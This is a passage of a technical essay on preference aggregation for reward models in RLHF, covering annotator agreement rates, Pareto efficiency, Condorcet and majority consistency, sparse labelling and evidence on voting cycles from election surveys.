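The researchers also examined why annotators disagreed, using samples of disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Differences over how long or detailed a response should be contributed to 38% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation contributed to about a fifth of each sample. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, accounted for 14% and 24%, respectively. More careful annotators might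 agree more often about errors, but they would still differ in taste. On value-laden questions, people also weigh neutrality against guidance and caution against helpfulness, as OpenAI notes in its introduction to CoVal, a dataset of such prompts.

Figures from 2026 vary widely with the task:

- *PrivacyAlign* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of responses from AI agents that handle private information. It has 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs, or about 2.6 per pair, and two annotators agreed on their preference 78.1% of the time. At that rate, three annotators would be unanimous on 67% of pairs.
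- In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two annotators agreed 56% of the time, only slightly more than if they had tossed coins. The independent model then predicts that five would be unanimous on 14% of pairs, compared with 6.25% for random rankings.
- For *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people compared corrections of ungrammatical text. They reached what the paper calls consensus on 62% of the pairs where three language models had all picked the same correction, and on 38% of the pairs where the models had split.

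Language models now do much of this labelling, and they agree with each other more than people do. *TaP* (2025) compared them with three doctoral students on 300 pairs of responses, and the models consistently agreed more than 90% of the time. If five models made independent errors at that rate, they would be unanimous on about three quarters of pairs, and Pareto efficiency would constrain the reward much more. But models may make the same mistakes. When people in the grammar study reached consensus on a pair, their choice matched the models' unanimous choice only 77% of the time. A reward that satisfied Pareto efficiency for those models would therefore have contradicted people on some pairs where the people agreed.

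### How the choice of responses affects unanimity

How often annotators agree also depends on which responses they are shown. If every response to a prompt takes the same view of a contested question, annotators who disagree about that question can still be unanimous about which response is better written.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that, within each country, people differed considerably in whether they preferred responses with traditional or secular values. The researchers also sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models in the usual way, and on average only 15% of the sets included a response that favoured traditional values. When they asked a model to write four responses that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%. A high rate of unanimity on ordinary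 samples may therefore show only that the responses differed too little for people to disagree about them.

The team used the second approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset with more than 233,000 comparisons. It includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, while most preference datasets have far fewer, often only one. Each annotator picked a favourite from four responses. Picking A shows that someone prefers A to B, C and D, but not how they rank the other three. The labels therefore establish a unanimous pair only if all of a prompt's annotators pick the same favourite. That response must then come first, which leaves 6 rankings. If even one person picks a different response, the labels rule out none of the 24 possible rankings, although the annotators could still agree about pairs that their choices did not reveal.

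### The Habermas Machine data

Complete rankings avoid this problem. The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements meant to win support from people who disagree about a political or social question. Data from its experiments contain 2,710 elections, in each of which five people ranked four statements on the same topic. Each election is the same size as the ABCD example, with six pairs of statements.

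We can estimate how many pairs were unanimous from a test by Nasipuri and colleagues, who fitted three reward models to samples of 500 elections. The test covered every pair on which a majority agreed, apart from any majority preferences that had to be dropped to break Condorcet cycles. The Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward misordered 2.24% of the unanimous pairs, 22.71% of the other pairs and 17.51% overall. The overall rate is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind, so if u is the unanimous share,

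2.24u + 22.71(1 − u) = 17.51, which gives u ≈ 25%.

The rates for the other two models give 25% and 26%. The close match is reassuring, but these figures are inferred from rounded averages, and only a direct count of the rankings could confirm them.

A unanimity rate of one quarter means about 1.5 of the six pairs per election, four times as many as random rankings would produce. In the independent model, five annotators reach this rate when any two of them agree on about 63% of pairs. The average number of unanimous pairs doesn't determine how many rankings are left in a typical election. If half the elections had one unanimous pair and half had two, each would have between 6 and 12 admissible rankings. If instead annotators were unanimous on every pair in a quarter of elections and on no pair in the rest, that quarter would have one admissible ranking and the rest would have all 24.

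A sample of 500 elections would contain roughly 750 unanimous pairs, and a reward that ordered statements at random would have practically no chance of getting all of them right. In this sense, Pareto efficiency over a whole dataset excludes almost every possible reward function. But the pairs are not independent tests, because a model that has learned a few qualities that everyone values, such as clear writing, could get most of them right. Pareto efficiency would still not determine the order of the other three quarters of the pairs, where people disagreed.

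### Is Pareto efficiency worth requiring?

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that Pareto efficiency is a very weak standard. An economy can be Pareto efficient while some people starve and others live in luxury, provided that no one can help the starving without taking something from the rich. The axiom rules out only outcomes that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off, so it doesn't determine how to treat people whose interests conflict.

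His objection also applies to reward models. In the college admissions example, the wealthier customers and the students who needed the Pell Grant disagreed about whether responses should mention it, so Pareto efficiency did not constrain how the reward ranked responses on that point. A reward that always matched the preferences of just one group would satisfy the axiom, whichever group it was.

Halpern and colleagues defend Pareto efficiency because violations help to locate faults in a learned reward. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit orders unanimous pairs correctly, so a mistake on such a pair is likely due to limits on the reward function, too little data or incomplete training, rather than how the loss weighs annotators against each other.

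This is a good reason to test for Pareto efficiency, but it does not answer Sen.

 

A reward that ordered responses at random would match the annotators' preference on a unanimous pair half the time, so one match is weak evidence that the method is sound. One mismatch is much stronger evidence against it, because a sound method should almost never produce one. Neither result shows whether the reward is fair to people when they disagree.

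Pareto efficiency constrains the reward more when the annotators are a few written principles. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each principle as a direction in the space of a language model's features, so that a principle prefers whichever response lies further along its direction. If the differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often, two principles at an angle of θ degrees agree on a share 1 − θ/180 of comparisons, which is half when they are at right angles. In a two-principle example that Hollender and Kraiczy take from Ge and colleagues, the directions are 135 degrees apart, so the principles would agree on a quarter of comparisons. By comparison, ten people who ranked at random would all agree on one pair in 512.

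## Response pairs judged by only one or two annotators

In the Habermas Machine data, five people rank the same statements, but most comparisons used to train reward models have a label from only one person. This changes what each axiom requires.

### How many people judge each pair

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers sent most comparisons to only one annotator each. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool used for calibration. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among those who labelled the training data. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reason that each of these pairs has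 only one annotator, because a second would roughly double the cost of labelling.

Researchers who study disagreement have to look for datasets with more judgements per pair than usual. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgements of every response. In one of its four datasets, only a small subset of comparisons had more than one annotator, and in another, reward models replaced human annotators. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had the most annotations per pair, with 25 on each of 500 pairs.

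| Data | People per pair |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | Mostly 1 |
| PrivacyAlign | About 2.6 on average |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 |
| MultiPref | 4 |
| Community Alignment | At least 10, on 2,582 prompts |
| Artificial Hivemind | 25, on 500 pairs |

These figures count annotators per pair, not comparisons per annotator. An annotator who labels thousands of pairs may be the only person who judged each one.

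### One label makes every pair unanimous

A pair with one label has a recorded win rate of 0 or 1, so it is trivially unanimous and the chosen response has a majority. Two labels either agree, which again makes the pair unanimous, or split and leave no majority. A majority that isn't unanimous therefore requires at least three annotators.

With one or two labels per pair, Pareto efficiency is equivalent to following the majority on every pair. If each pair has one label, the reward must reproduce every label. When the labels cover all pairs of a prompt's responses, one ranking is admissible if the labels form a ranking, and none if they contain a cycle. Pareto efficiency is the strongest constraint here, since a reward that reproduces every label also satisfies both majority axioms. In the ABCD example, where five people gave complete rankings, it was the weakest constraint and left 12 rankings.

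This conclusion depends on how we treat annotators who never judged the pair. Xiao and colleagues define Pareto efficiency over the comparisons that exist, so the axiom constrains every labelled pair. If we required an explicit preference from every annotator, a pair with one label from a group of 40 would never count as unanimous, and the axiom would constrain no pairs.

The axioms can reasonably apply either to the sample of collected labels or to the population whose preferences those labels are supposed to represent.

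### Applying the axioms to the sample

When each pair in a sample has only one label, Pareto efficiency over that sample means matching every label, including the mistaken ones. A developer might not want this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could mark a response as slightly or much better than the other, and the slight preferences were so inconsistent when comparisons were repeated that the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. A reward that was Pareto efficient over the full sample would have to match the slight preferences too.

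When only one or two annotators judge each pair, Pareto efficiency applied to the sampled labels may be impossible to satisfy. Suppose one annotator prefers A to B, a second prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Each pair is unanimous in the sample, but no reward can match all three labels. Complete rankings never cause this problem, because their unanimous preferences always form a partial order.

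Suppose each pair of responses gets one label, decided by a coin flip. Four responses form six pairs, so there are 64 equally likely sets of labels, of which 24 (37.5%) match a ranking. For m responses, the probability that the labels match a ranking is m!/2^(m(m−1)/2), and the probability that some response wins all its comparisons is m/2^(m−1).

| Responses | Pairs | Labels form a ranking | One response wins all its labels |
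|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% | 31% |
| 6 | 15 | 2% | 19% |
| 9 | 36 | 0.0005% | 4% |

Real labels are more orderly than this, but they can form cycles even when annotators agree. Suppose everyone's settled ranking is ABCD and each label independently matches it 80% of the time, the rate estimated earlier from people's repeated choices. The six labels then form a ranking in 57% of cases, including the 26% of cases where they all match ABCD. In the other 43%, the labels contain a cycle, so no reward satisfies Pareto efficiency over the sample.

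Labels from only one or two annotators can be treated as noisy estimates of a true ranking. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) traces this approach to Condorcet, who in 1785 assumed that each voter has a fixed probability of ordering any pair correctly. H. Peyton Young later showed that the most likely true ranking under this model is the one Kemeny's rule picks, which contradicts as few votes as possible. If the labels contain a cycle, the most likely ranking must contradict some of them, so a reward that violates the axiom over the sample may have corrected an annotator's mistake.

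### Applying the axioms to the population

Dai and Fleisig define unanimity over a population that includes people who labelled nothing. Under this definition, the axiom no longer requires the reward to copy annotators' mistakes, but one or two labels are hardly enough to test whether the reward satisfies it.

Take a pair on which 60% of people prefer a and 40% prefer b. One label from a random person sides with the minority 40% of the time. Two labels agree 52% of the time, and when they do, they side with the minority with probability

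0.4² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 31%.

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. Pareto efficiency requires nothing on this pair when applied to the whole population, because it only constrains the reward when everyone agrees. But if the sample contains only one randomly chosen annotator, that person's preference counts as unanimous, and the reward must follow it. In 40% of cases, the reward must then rank B above A, the opposite of what most people want.

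We need far more labels to establish near-unanimity. If fewer than 95% of people prefer a to b, then n random people all choose a with probability below 0.95ⁿ. This bound first falls below 5% at n = 59, so it takes 59 unanimous labels to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of people prefer a. Fewer labels support weaker claims. The last column of the table gives the smallest share of people preferring a that is consistent, at 95% confidence, with unanimous labels for a.

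| Labels on the pair | Chance that most labels side with the minority in a 60/40 population | Share preferring a, if all labels favour a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | At least 5% |
| 3 | 35% | At least 37% |
| 5 | 32% | At least 55% |
| 25 | 15% | At least 89% |
| 59 | 6% | At least 95% |

At this level of confidence, it takes five unanimous labels just to establish that a majority prefers a. Even the 25 labels per pair in *Artificial Hivemind* would be too few to establish 95% agreement.

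A sample from a large population can't prove unanimity, because it could miss any share of dissenters below 100% by chance. Even in a small group, we would have to ask everyone. If one of 40 contractors disagrees with the rest, a random sample of 39 still misses the dissenter one time in 40. But a single sincere and accurate label on the other side is enough to disprove unanimity.

Collecting more pairs does not solve this if each has only one label. The labels can be exactly the same whether everyone agrees on every pair or every pair splits people 60/40. Two labels per pair would be enough to estimate the average agreement, but not how many pairs are unanimous, as the two models of 73% agreement showed earlier.

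### Xiao and colleagues' theorem

The Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count and so fails the majority axioms, yet RLHF works well in practice. Xiao and colleagues attribute this success to the scarcity of labels, which they argue prevents the conditions for those failures from arising in practice.

They assume that for any two of a prompt's responses, exactly one annotator has stated a preference. Different people may judge different pairs, and even one person's labels may contain a cycle. Under this assumption, they prove that the fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

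The result follows from the Borda equivalence. A response that wins all its labels has the highest Borda count. If the labels form a ranking of the m responses, the first has m − 1 wins, the second has m − 2, and so on down to 0, so ordering the responses by Borda count reproduces the ranking.

Xiao and colleagues also show that the fit fails Pareto efficiency over the sample. When three labels form a cycle, all three responses receive the same reward, which contradicts every label. They consider this limitation unimportant because no method could satisfy the axiom in that case. Their defence holds under their assumption, because when every pair is labelled and the labels contain no cycle, the labels form a ranking and the fit reproduces it.

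When a response wins all its labels, only the small penalty on large rewards mentioned earlier keeps the fitted rewards finite, so the size of the winner's lead depends on that penalty.

For pairs with several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose to replace the labels with the majority's choice before fitting:

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), summed over pairs where a majority prefers a to b.

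This is the Copeland method described earlier. They prove that the method satisfies both majority axioms and Pareto efficiency when every annotator ranks all the responses. The argument for Pareto efficiency is the same as the earlier one for the Borda count, with majority contests in place of win rates. When two annotators disagree on a pair, the pair drops out of the loss, whereas the ordinary loss would pull the two responses' rewards together.

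With one label per pair, the new loss is identical to the old one. Xiao and colleagues accept that current practice satisfies the majority axioms for "largely incidental" reasons, namely the cost of hiring more annotators. They describe their study as primarily theoretical and support their explanation of RLHF's success with proofs rather than experiments.

Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on majority labels and another on every label, though not to test these axioms. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the first model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the second. Each model's average was about the same on pairs that divided the annotators.

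### Does a majority of one count as a majority?

The theorem is correct, but the Condorcet winner it covers may be a winner only in the collected labels, not in the population. Suppose one fifth of the population ranks four responses in the order ABCD, and the other four fifths are spread evenly over all 24 rankings. For each pair, 60% of the population then prefers the response that comes earlier in ABCD, so the majority ranking is ABCD. We collect one label for each of the six pairs, each from a different random person.

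In 52% of cases, one response wins all its labels. That response is A in 22% of all cases and one of the others in 30%, so when Condorcet consistency over the sample requires a particular winner, that winner is wrong more often than right. The labels form a complete ranking in 40% of cases, but that ranking is ABCD in only 5% of all cases.

The errors come from treating one annotator's choice as the result of a vote, not from the loss function. With accurate win rates, the Borda counts of A, B, C and D would be 0.60, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.40, and the fit would rank them correctly.

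If one randomly chosen person ranks all four responses, as an InstructGPT contractor did, there is always a label winner, and it is A 40% of the time. By the theorem, the reward then ranks the responses as that person did. This is fair in the sense that each person has an equal chance of being chosen, but the usual argument for majority rule, that more people get what they want, does not apply.

Xiao and colleagues want a language model to reflect the size of a majority. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer another, they suggest that the model produce the responses with those probabilities. But if only one annotator labels the pair, the chosen response has a win rate of 100% in the data. A model that matched the data would always produce that response, and there is a 40% chance that it is the one the minority prefers.

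A defender of the theorem could reply that a reward model shares its parameters across thousands of prompts, so labels from many people jointly determine how it scores a given kind of response. This better explains how single labels can produce a useful reward, but the theorem requires each response's reward to be free to fit its own labels, so it doesn't apply to a model with shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues list both the sparse sample and the need to generalise across prompts among the features that obscure which aggregation rule a real reward model follows.

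In the earlier example of five people and three colours, suppose thousands of prompts each have a red, a blue and a green response, and each pair gets a label from one of the five people, chosen at random for that pair. Every pair then has exactly one label, as the theorem requires. But if the reward depends only on colour, fitting it pools the labels into the win rates we saw before, and red ranks first although blue is the Condorcet winner. A reward model could satisfy the majority axioms over the sample by memorising each label, but it would then reproduce individual annotators' idiosyncratic choices. If it generalises instead, it can recover the population's preferences, but it aggregates them by something like the Borda count and can fail the same axioms over the population.

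### Voting with most of the votes missing

In 2005, Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang introduced the concepts of possible and necessary winners for elections with incomplete ballots. A response is a possible winner if it wins under at least one way of filling in the missing preferences, and a necessary winner if it wins under all of them.

With one label per pair, these concepts exclude very little. Suppose n annotators together label each pair of m responses once, and each annotator's labels are consistent with some ranking. Each response appears in only m − 1 labels, so at most m − 1 annotators have placed anything above it, and all the others could rank it first. If n is greater than 2(m − 1), those others are a majority, so any response could be the Condorcet winner and none is a necessary Condorcet winner.

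For nine responses with one label per pair, the argument needs only 17 annotators. In a group of 40, a response that lost all eight of its comparisons could still be the group's Condorcet winner. With two labels per pair, the argument needs 33 annotators, so it still holds for a group of 40. We therefore cannot identify, from the labels alone, any ranking that Condorcet consistency over the whole group rules out.

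Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer proved that when voters have ranked only some pairs, deciding whether an option is a possible Borda winner is NP-complete, though checking for a necessary winner is easy.

These results consider every way of filling in the missing votes, however unlikely. If we choose annotators at random, we can estimate the result of any rule that needs only information we can get by asking each person about a few responses. Pairwise questions let us estimate win rates, which are enough for the Borda count, Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule, but not for plurality. If half the population ranks three responses ABC and half CBA, every win rate is 50%, and nobody ranks B first. If the halves rank them BAC and CAB, every win rate is still 50%, but half the population ranks B first. If each pairwise label comes from a different person, we can't distinguish these two cases, however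 many labels we collect.

Estimating the Borda count also takes fewer labels than checking the majority axioms. If a different random person compares a response with each of 99 others, the labels give its average win rate to within about 10 percentage points, but only one vote on each pair. Identifying a 60% majority correctly 95% of the time takes about 65 labels per pair, or roughly 2,300 labels for all 36 pairs among nine responses to one prompt.

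## How often a Condorcet winner exists, and what it settles

Suppose we have enough labels to know which response the majority prefers in every pair. If one of the m responses is a Condorcet winner, Condorcet consistency requires ranking it first but allows any order for the rest, so (m − 1)! of the m! rankings remain. Identifying one ranking of ten responses takes log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits, where each bit halves the number of possible rankings, and Condorcet consistency provides log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 of them. Pairwise majority consistency provides all 21.8 if the majority preferences contain no cycle, because only the majority ranking then satisfies it.

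These figures understate how much first place matters. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, training pushes the language model towards the response with the highest reward, and the order of the others makes little difference. Lower places matter more when the penalty is strong, or when a developer samples a few responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If a sample of four leaves out the Condorcet winner of all ten responses, ranking that winner first does not determine which of the four should get the highest reward.

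### Random rankings

Voting theorists often start by assuming that every annotator picks a ranking uniformly at random, which they call impartial culture. Suppose there are three annotators and three responses, and the first annotator ranks the responses ABC. The majorities form a cycle only if the other two annotators rank them BCA and CAB, in either order. That is 2 of the 36 possible combinations, so 1 in 18 profiles has no Condorcet winner.

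With many annotators, the majority margins of A over B and of A over C are approximately normal, with a correlation of 1/3. They are correlated because a random ranking puts A above or below both rivals two thirds of the time and between them one third of the time. The probability that both margins are positive is

1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304.

Each of the three responses has a 30.4% chance of being the Condorcet winner, so the probability that a winner exists is 91.2%, leaving an 8.8% chance that there is none. The same method gives the probabilities for more than three responses.

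| Responses | No Condorcet winner (random rankings, many annotators) | Bits the axiom supplies if there is a winner | Bits needed for a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 17.5% | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 25.1% | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 48.9% | 3.3 | 21.8 |
| 20 | 68.1% | 4.3 | 61.1 |

As the number of responses grows, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner approaches 1. Pairwise majority consistency stops applying with even fewer responses, since a single cycle anywhere rules it out. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, and each set has an 8.8% chance of forming a cycle, so the expected number of such cycles is about ten. When pairwise majority consistency applies, it determines far more of the ranking than Condorcet consistency does, but on random rankings it applies less often.

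### A theorem about many responses

Random rankings imply that no response is better than any other. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) relax this assumption with the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Random rankings are the special case where all the weights are equal.

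The theorem fixes the number of annotators at three or more and lets the number of responses, m, grow, while all weights stay between two fixed positive bounds. The probability of at least one Condorcet cycle is then at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂m),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. No reward can agree with every majority in a cycle, so Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully represent human preferences.

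The exponential follows from an equivalent description of the Luce model, in which each annotator draws a separate random score for every response and sorts the responses by score. If we divide the m responses into groups of three, the groups share no scores, so whether one group forms a cycle is independent of the others. If each group forms a cycle with probability at least q, the chance that none does is at most (1 − q)^⌊m/3⌋. For three annotators and equal weights, q is 1/18, and the chance of no cycle among 300 responses is below 0.4%. For nine responses, however, this argument shows only that the chance of a cycle is at least about 16%.

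*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* misstates this result when it attributes to Liu and colleagues the claim that a cycle becomes almost certain "as the annotator pool grows". The theorem concerns a growing number of responses, not annotators. Adding annotators usually makes a cycle less likely in the Luce model. Suppose three responses have weights 3, 2 and 1. Three annotators produce a cycle with probability 1/30. In the whole population, 60% prefer the first response to the second, 67% prefer the second to the third, and 75% prefer the first to the third. As the panel grows, its majorities come to match these preferences and the chance of a cycle approaches zero. If the weights are equal, the chance rises with more annotators, but only from 5.6% to 8.8%.

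In this model, the population's majorities follow the weights and form a ranking, so cycles among responses with different weights are due to chance in sampling a small panel. The theorem is a good reason to expect cycles when three or five people judge hundreds of responses, but it doesn't show that a whole society's preferences contain them.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how quickly the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks. For n annotators and m responses it falls roughly as

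m^(1 − n/⌈n/2⌉),

ignoring logarithmic factors. With three annotators this is 1/√m, so four times as many responses halve the chance. With five annotators the exponent is −2/3, and with any even number it is −1.

Even a strong favourite can fail to be a Condorcet winner. Suppose one response has ten times the weight of every other, so any given annotator prefers it to any given rival 91% of the time. With three annotators, at least two will still prefer a given rival 2.3% of the time. Among 100 rivals, we should therefore expect about two to beat the favourite.

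Both results depend on annotators disagreeing about each extra response independently of the others. In the Luce model, an annotator who ranks one long response unusually low is no more likely to rank another long response unusually low. Real annotators have tastes that apply to many responses, and these tastes can prevent cycles altogether.

### Evidence from elections

The largest body of evidence on real people comes from politics. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, analysed surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, with more than 424,000 respondents. They derived rankings from respondents' ratings of up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale.

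All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner, as did 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011, where the cycle disappeared when the researchers weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also looked for cycles lower in the ranking and found that five of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates formed one. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* (Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman, 2002) cites an estimate of about 5% for voters who choose at random among all orderings, including those with ties, which would have produced about 400 cycles.

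Close votes did not produce cycles either. In the Dutch survey of 2017, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. A slightly different sample would probably not have contained a cycle, because both results would have to flip while D66 kept its lead over GroenLinks, and only about 5% of respondents held the one ranking that favours both flips (GroenLinks, VVD, D66).

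Barbaro and Kurella mention two national elections, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016, in which earlier researchers found likely cycles. They also cite a study by Desai and Kalandrakis of 196 parliamentary elections. Most of these had no strict Condorcet winner, although each had at least one party that no other party beat. Condorcet consistency, as defined here, requires nothing when an unbeaten response ties with another.

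In the survey data, Barbaro and Kurella found that 93.4% of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners, a higher rate than Bruns and Ichim calculated for three to five options. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda count, so when voters' preferences are as structured as they were in this survey data, it would usually rank the Condorcet winner first without correction.

### Small panels more often pick the wrong winner

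Regenwetter and colleagues treated election surveys from Germany, France and the United States as if each were a whole population with known majorities. They drew 10,000 random samples of each size and recorded how often a sample contained a cycle and how often its majorities matched the full survey. The table gives three of their cases, each with three parties or candidates.

| Survey | Sample size | Cycle | Correct winner | Correct full ranking |
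|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1996 | 20 | Under 1% | 86% | 58% |
| Germany, 1976 | 3 | 2% | 46% | 11% |
| French Communists, 1988 | 3 | Far below 1% | Over 99% | 76% |

In the German case, three incorrect rankings were each at least twice as likely as the correct one, and even samples of 2,000 voters produced the correct winner only about 81% of the time. The Communists' preferences were so similar that a sample of three was enough to identify the correct winner.

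A typical panel of annotators is closer to 3 people than to 2,000. In all the groups that Regenwetter and colleagues studied, a wrong majority ranking was more common than a cycle. An audit that reports only how often a panel has a Condorcet winner would therefore miss the more common problem.

### Tastes that prevent cycles

Duncan Black identified the best-known condition, single-peaked preferences, in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose four responses have 50, 150, 300 and 600 words, and annotators differ only in the length they want. If an odd number of annotators are lined up by the length of their favourite response, the middle annotator's favourite is the Condorcet winner. Against any longer response, it has the support of that annotator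 and everyone on the shorter side, which is a majority, and the same argument works against any shorter response. Removing the winner leaves preferences that are still single-peaked, so repeating the process gives the whole majority ranking, which therefore has no cycle.

Length is a realistic example because annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 often disagreed over length or detail. A Condorcet winner can exist even when preferences are not perfectly single-peaked. In a cycle of three responses, each response comes last for some annotators, so a cycle is less likely when few annotators rank the middle response last. In the Dutch survey, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked D66, the middle party, last of the three, and about 80% had single-peaked preferences over the parties.

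A second condition allows any number of dimensions. Describe each response by a vector of features x, such as its length, warmth and accuracy, and suppose an annotator with weights θ gives it utility θ·x. Suppose also that the weights are distributed symmetrically about a centre μ, so that θ and its mirror image 2μ − θ are equally common. Take two responses that differ by d = a − b, with μ·d > 0. If an annotator prefers b, then θ·d < 0, and the mirror-image annotator has

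(2μ − θ)·d = 2μ·d − θ·d > 0,

and so prefers a. Every opponent of a is therefore matched by a supporter. If the weights are normally distributed, some supporters are left over and a wins a strict majority. The majority ranking is then the ranking by μ·x, which is itself a linear reward, and there are no cycles however many responses we add.

This is the opposite of the result in the Luce model, because here a finite set of weights determines an annotator's opinion of every response. But the symmetry of the population doesn't carry over to a sample of three annotators. Their weights form a triangle, which has no centre of symmetry, so their majorities can still cycle.

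### When cycles return

Three people are also enough to rule out a Condorcet winner when every combination of features is available. Suppose that a response's length and formality define a point on a plane, each annotator prefers responses closer to their own ideal point, and the three ideal points form a triangle. No response lies on all three lines through the triangle's sides. Moving a response straight towards a line it is not on brings it closer to the ideal points at both ends of that side, so two of the three annotators prefer the new version. A majority therefore always prefers some other response.

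According to Barbaro and Kurella, Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a Condorcet winner in several dimensions requires radially symmetric preferences, with people's ideals balanced in opposite directions around it. They consider such symmetry highly unlikely in a large national election. Richard McKelvey showed in 1979 that without it, a cycle can extend across all the options. Whoever controls the order of the votes could then, in theory, steer a majority from any option to any other.

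Elections rarely have cycles despite these results, even though one dimension was usually not enough to explain the voters' ratings. Barbaro and Kurella needed two dimensions in 34% of elections and three in 49%. Cycles may be rare because the voters were choosing among a handful of parties, and ideology explained much of how they rated them. The cycles in Plott's and McKelvey's setting may need options that were not on the ballot.

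A language model can write those options because it can keep making small changes to a response, such as making it slightly shorter and slightly more formal, whereas the options on a ballot are fixed. Four sampled responses may well have a Condorcet winner even if the set of all possible responses has none. Testing Condorcet consistency on a few responses per prompt therefore overstates how much it constrains a reward used to search through many more.

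### How often might annotators' rankings of responses cycle?

Evidence about parties is only indirect evidence about language model responses. Liu and colleagues checked their rates on simulated rankings, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran their training experiments on invented populations with preferences about colours. Neither study measures how often annotators' rankings of real responses lack a Condorcet winner.

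*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* comes closer, using ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues from MT-Bench to measure how much of a reward's misfit comes from win rates that no single score can reproduce. This part of the misfit grew as the reward model used more detailed features, because a model that distinguishes more responses has more comparisons to fit. It doesn't count majority cycles, since win rates can be impossible to fit even without a cycle. For example, if 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, the majorities form the ranking ABC. A Bradley–Terry reward still can't fit all three figures, because each requires a gap of 0.41, but the gaps between A and B and between B and C add up to 0.81 between A and C.

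The complete rankings from the Habermas Machine elections would show how many elections contained cycles, but we can't work this out from the average error rates that Nasipuri and colleagues report. If the rankings were random, 13.9% of such elections would have no Condorcet winner.

We can improve on that figure with the earlier estimate that about a quarter of the statement pairs were unanimous. Suppose each election has one common ranking, which each person holds with probability s, and everyone else ranks at random. A unanimity rate of 25% then requires s to be about 0.51. If three or more people hold the common ranking, its first choice is the Condorcet winner. If exactly two hold it, there is no winner in 1/9 of cases, and if fewer do, there is no winner in 13.9% of cases, as with random rankings. Weighting these cases by their probabilities, we estimate that about 6% of the elections,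 or roughly 150 of the 2,710, have no Condorcet winner.

This estimate could be much too high or much too low, because the same rate of unanimity could occur with no cycles if people's disagreements are single-peaked, or with more cycles if participants tend to split into three camps. But if the true rate of cycles is anywhere near 6%, Condorcet consistency applies to the great majority of these elections and excludes three quarters of the rankings in each.

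### The Smith set

When there is no Condorcet winner, requiring the reward to rank the whole Smith set above everything else is a weaker requirement that can still exclude some rankings. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group by majority. It always exists, and it contains one response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, so the requirement is a natural extension of Condorcet consistency.

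After the one-annotator swap in the earlier ABCD example, the Smith set is {A, B, C}, so the extended axiom puts D last and leaves 6 rankings instead of 12.

If the Smith set contains k of m responses, k!(m − k)! rankings remain possible. For ten responses, a Smith set of three provides 6.9 bits of information, about twice as much as a single winner, because it splits the responses more evenly. A Smith set containing all ten provides no information.

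Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the responses divide uniquely into tiers, where each tier is a single response or forms a cycle, and every response beats all those in lower tiers. The top tier is the Smith set, which they call the Condorcet winning set. Requiring the reward to respect the tiers generalises pairwise majority consistency, since the tiers form the majority ranking when each contains one response. It also keeps the constraints between tiers when there is a cycle, whereas pairwise majority consistency drops every constraint, even if the only cycle is near the bottom.

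This is more useful when the top tier, called the Smith set, is small. If independent fair coin flips decided each pairwise majority, the Smith set would include every response 37.5% of the time with four responses and 96% of the time with ten. In all but one of the elections that Barbaro and Kurella studied, it contained a single party or candidate.

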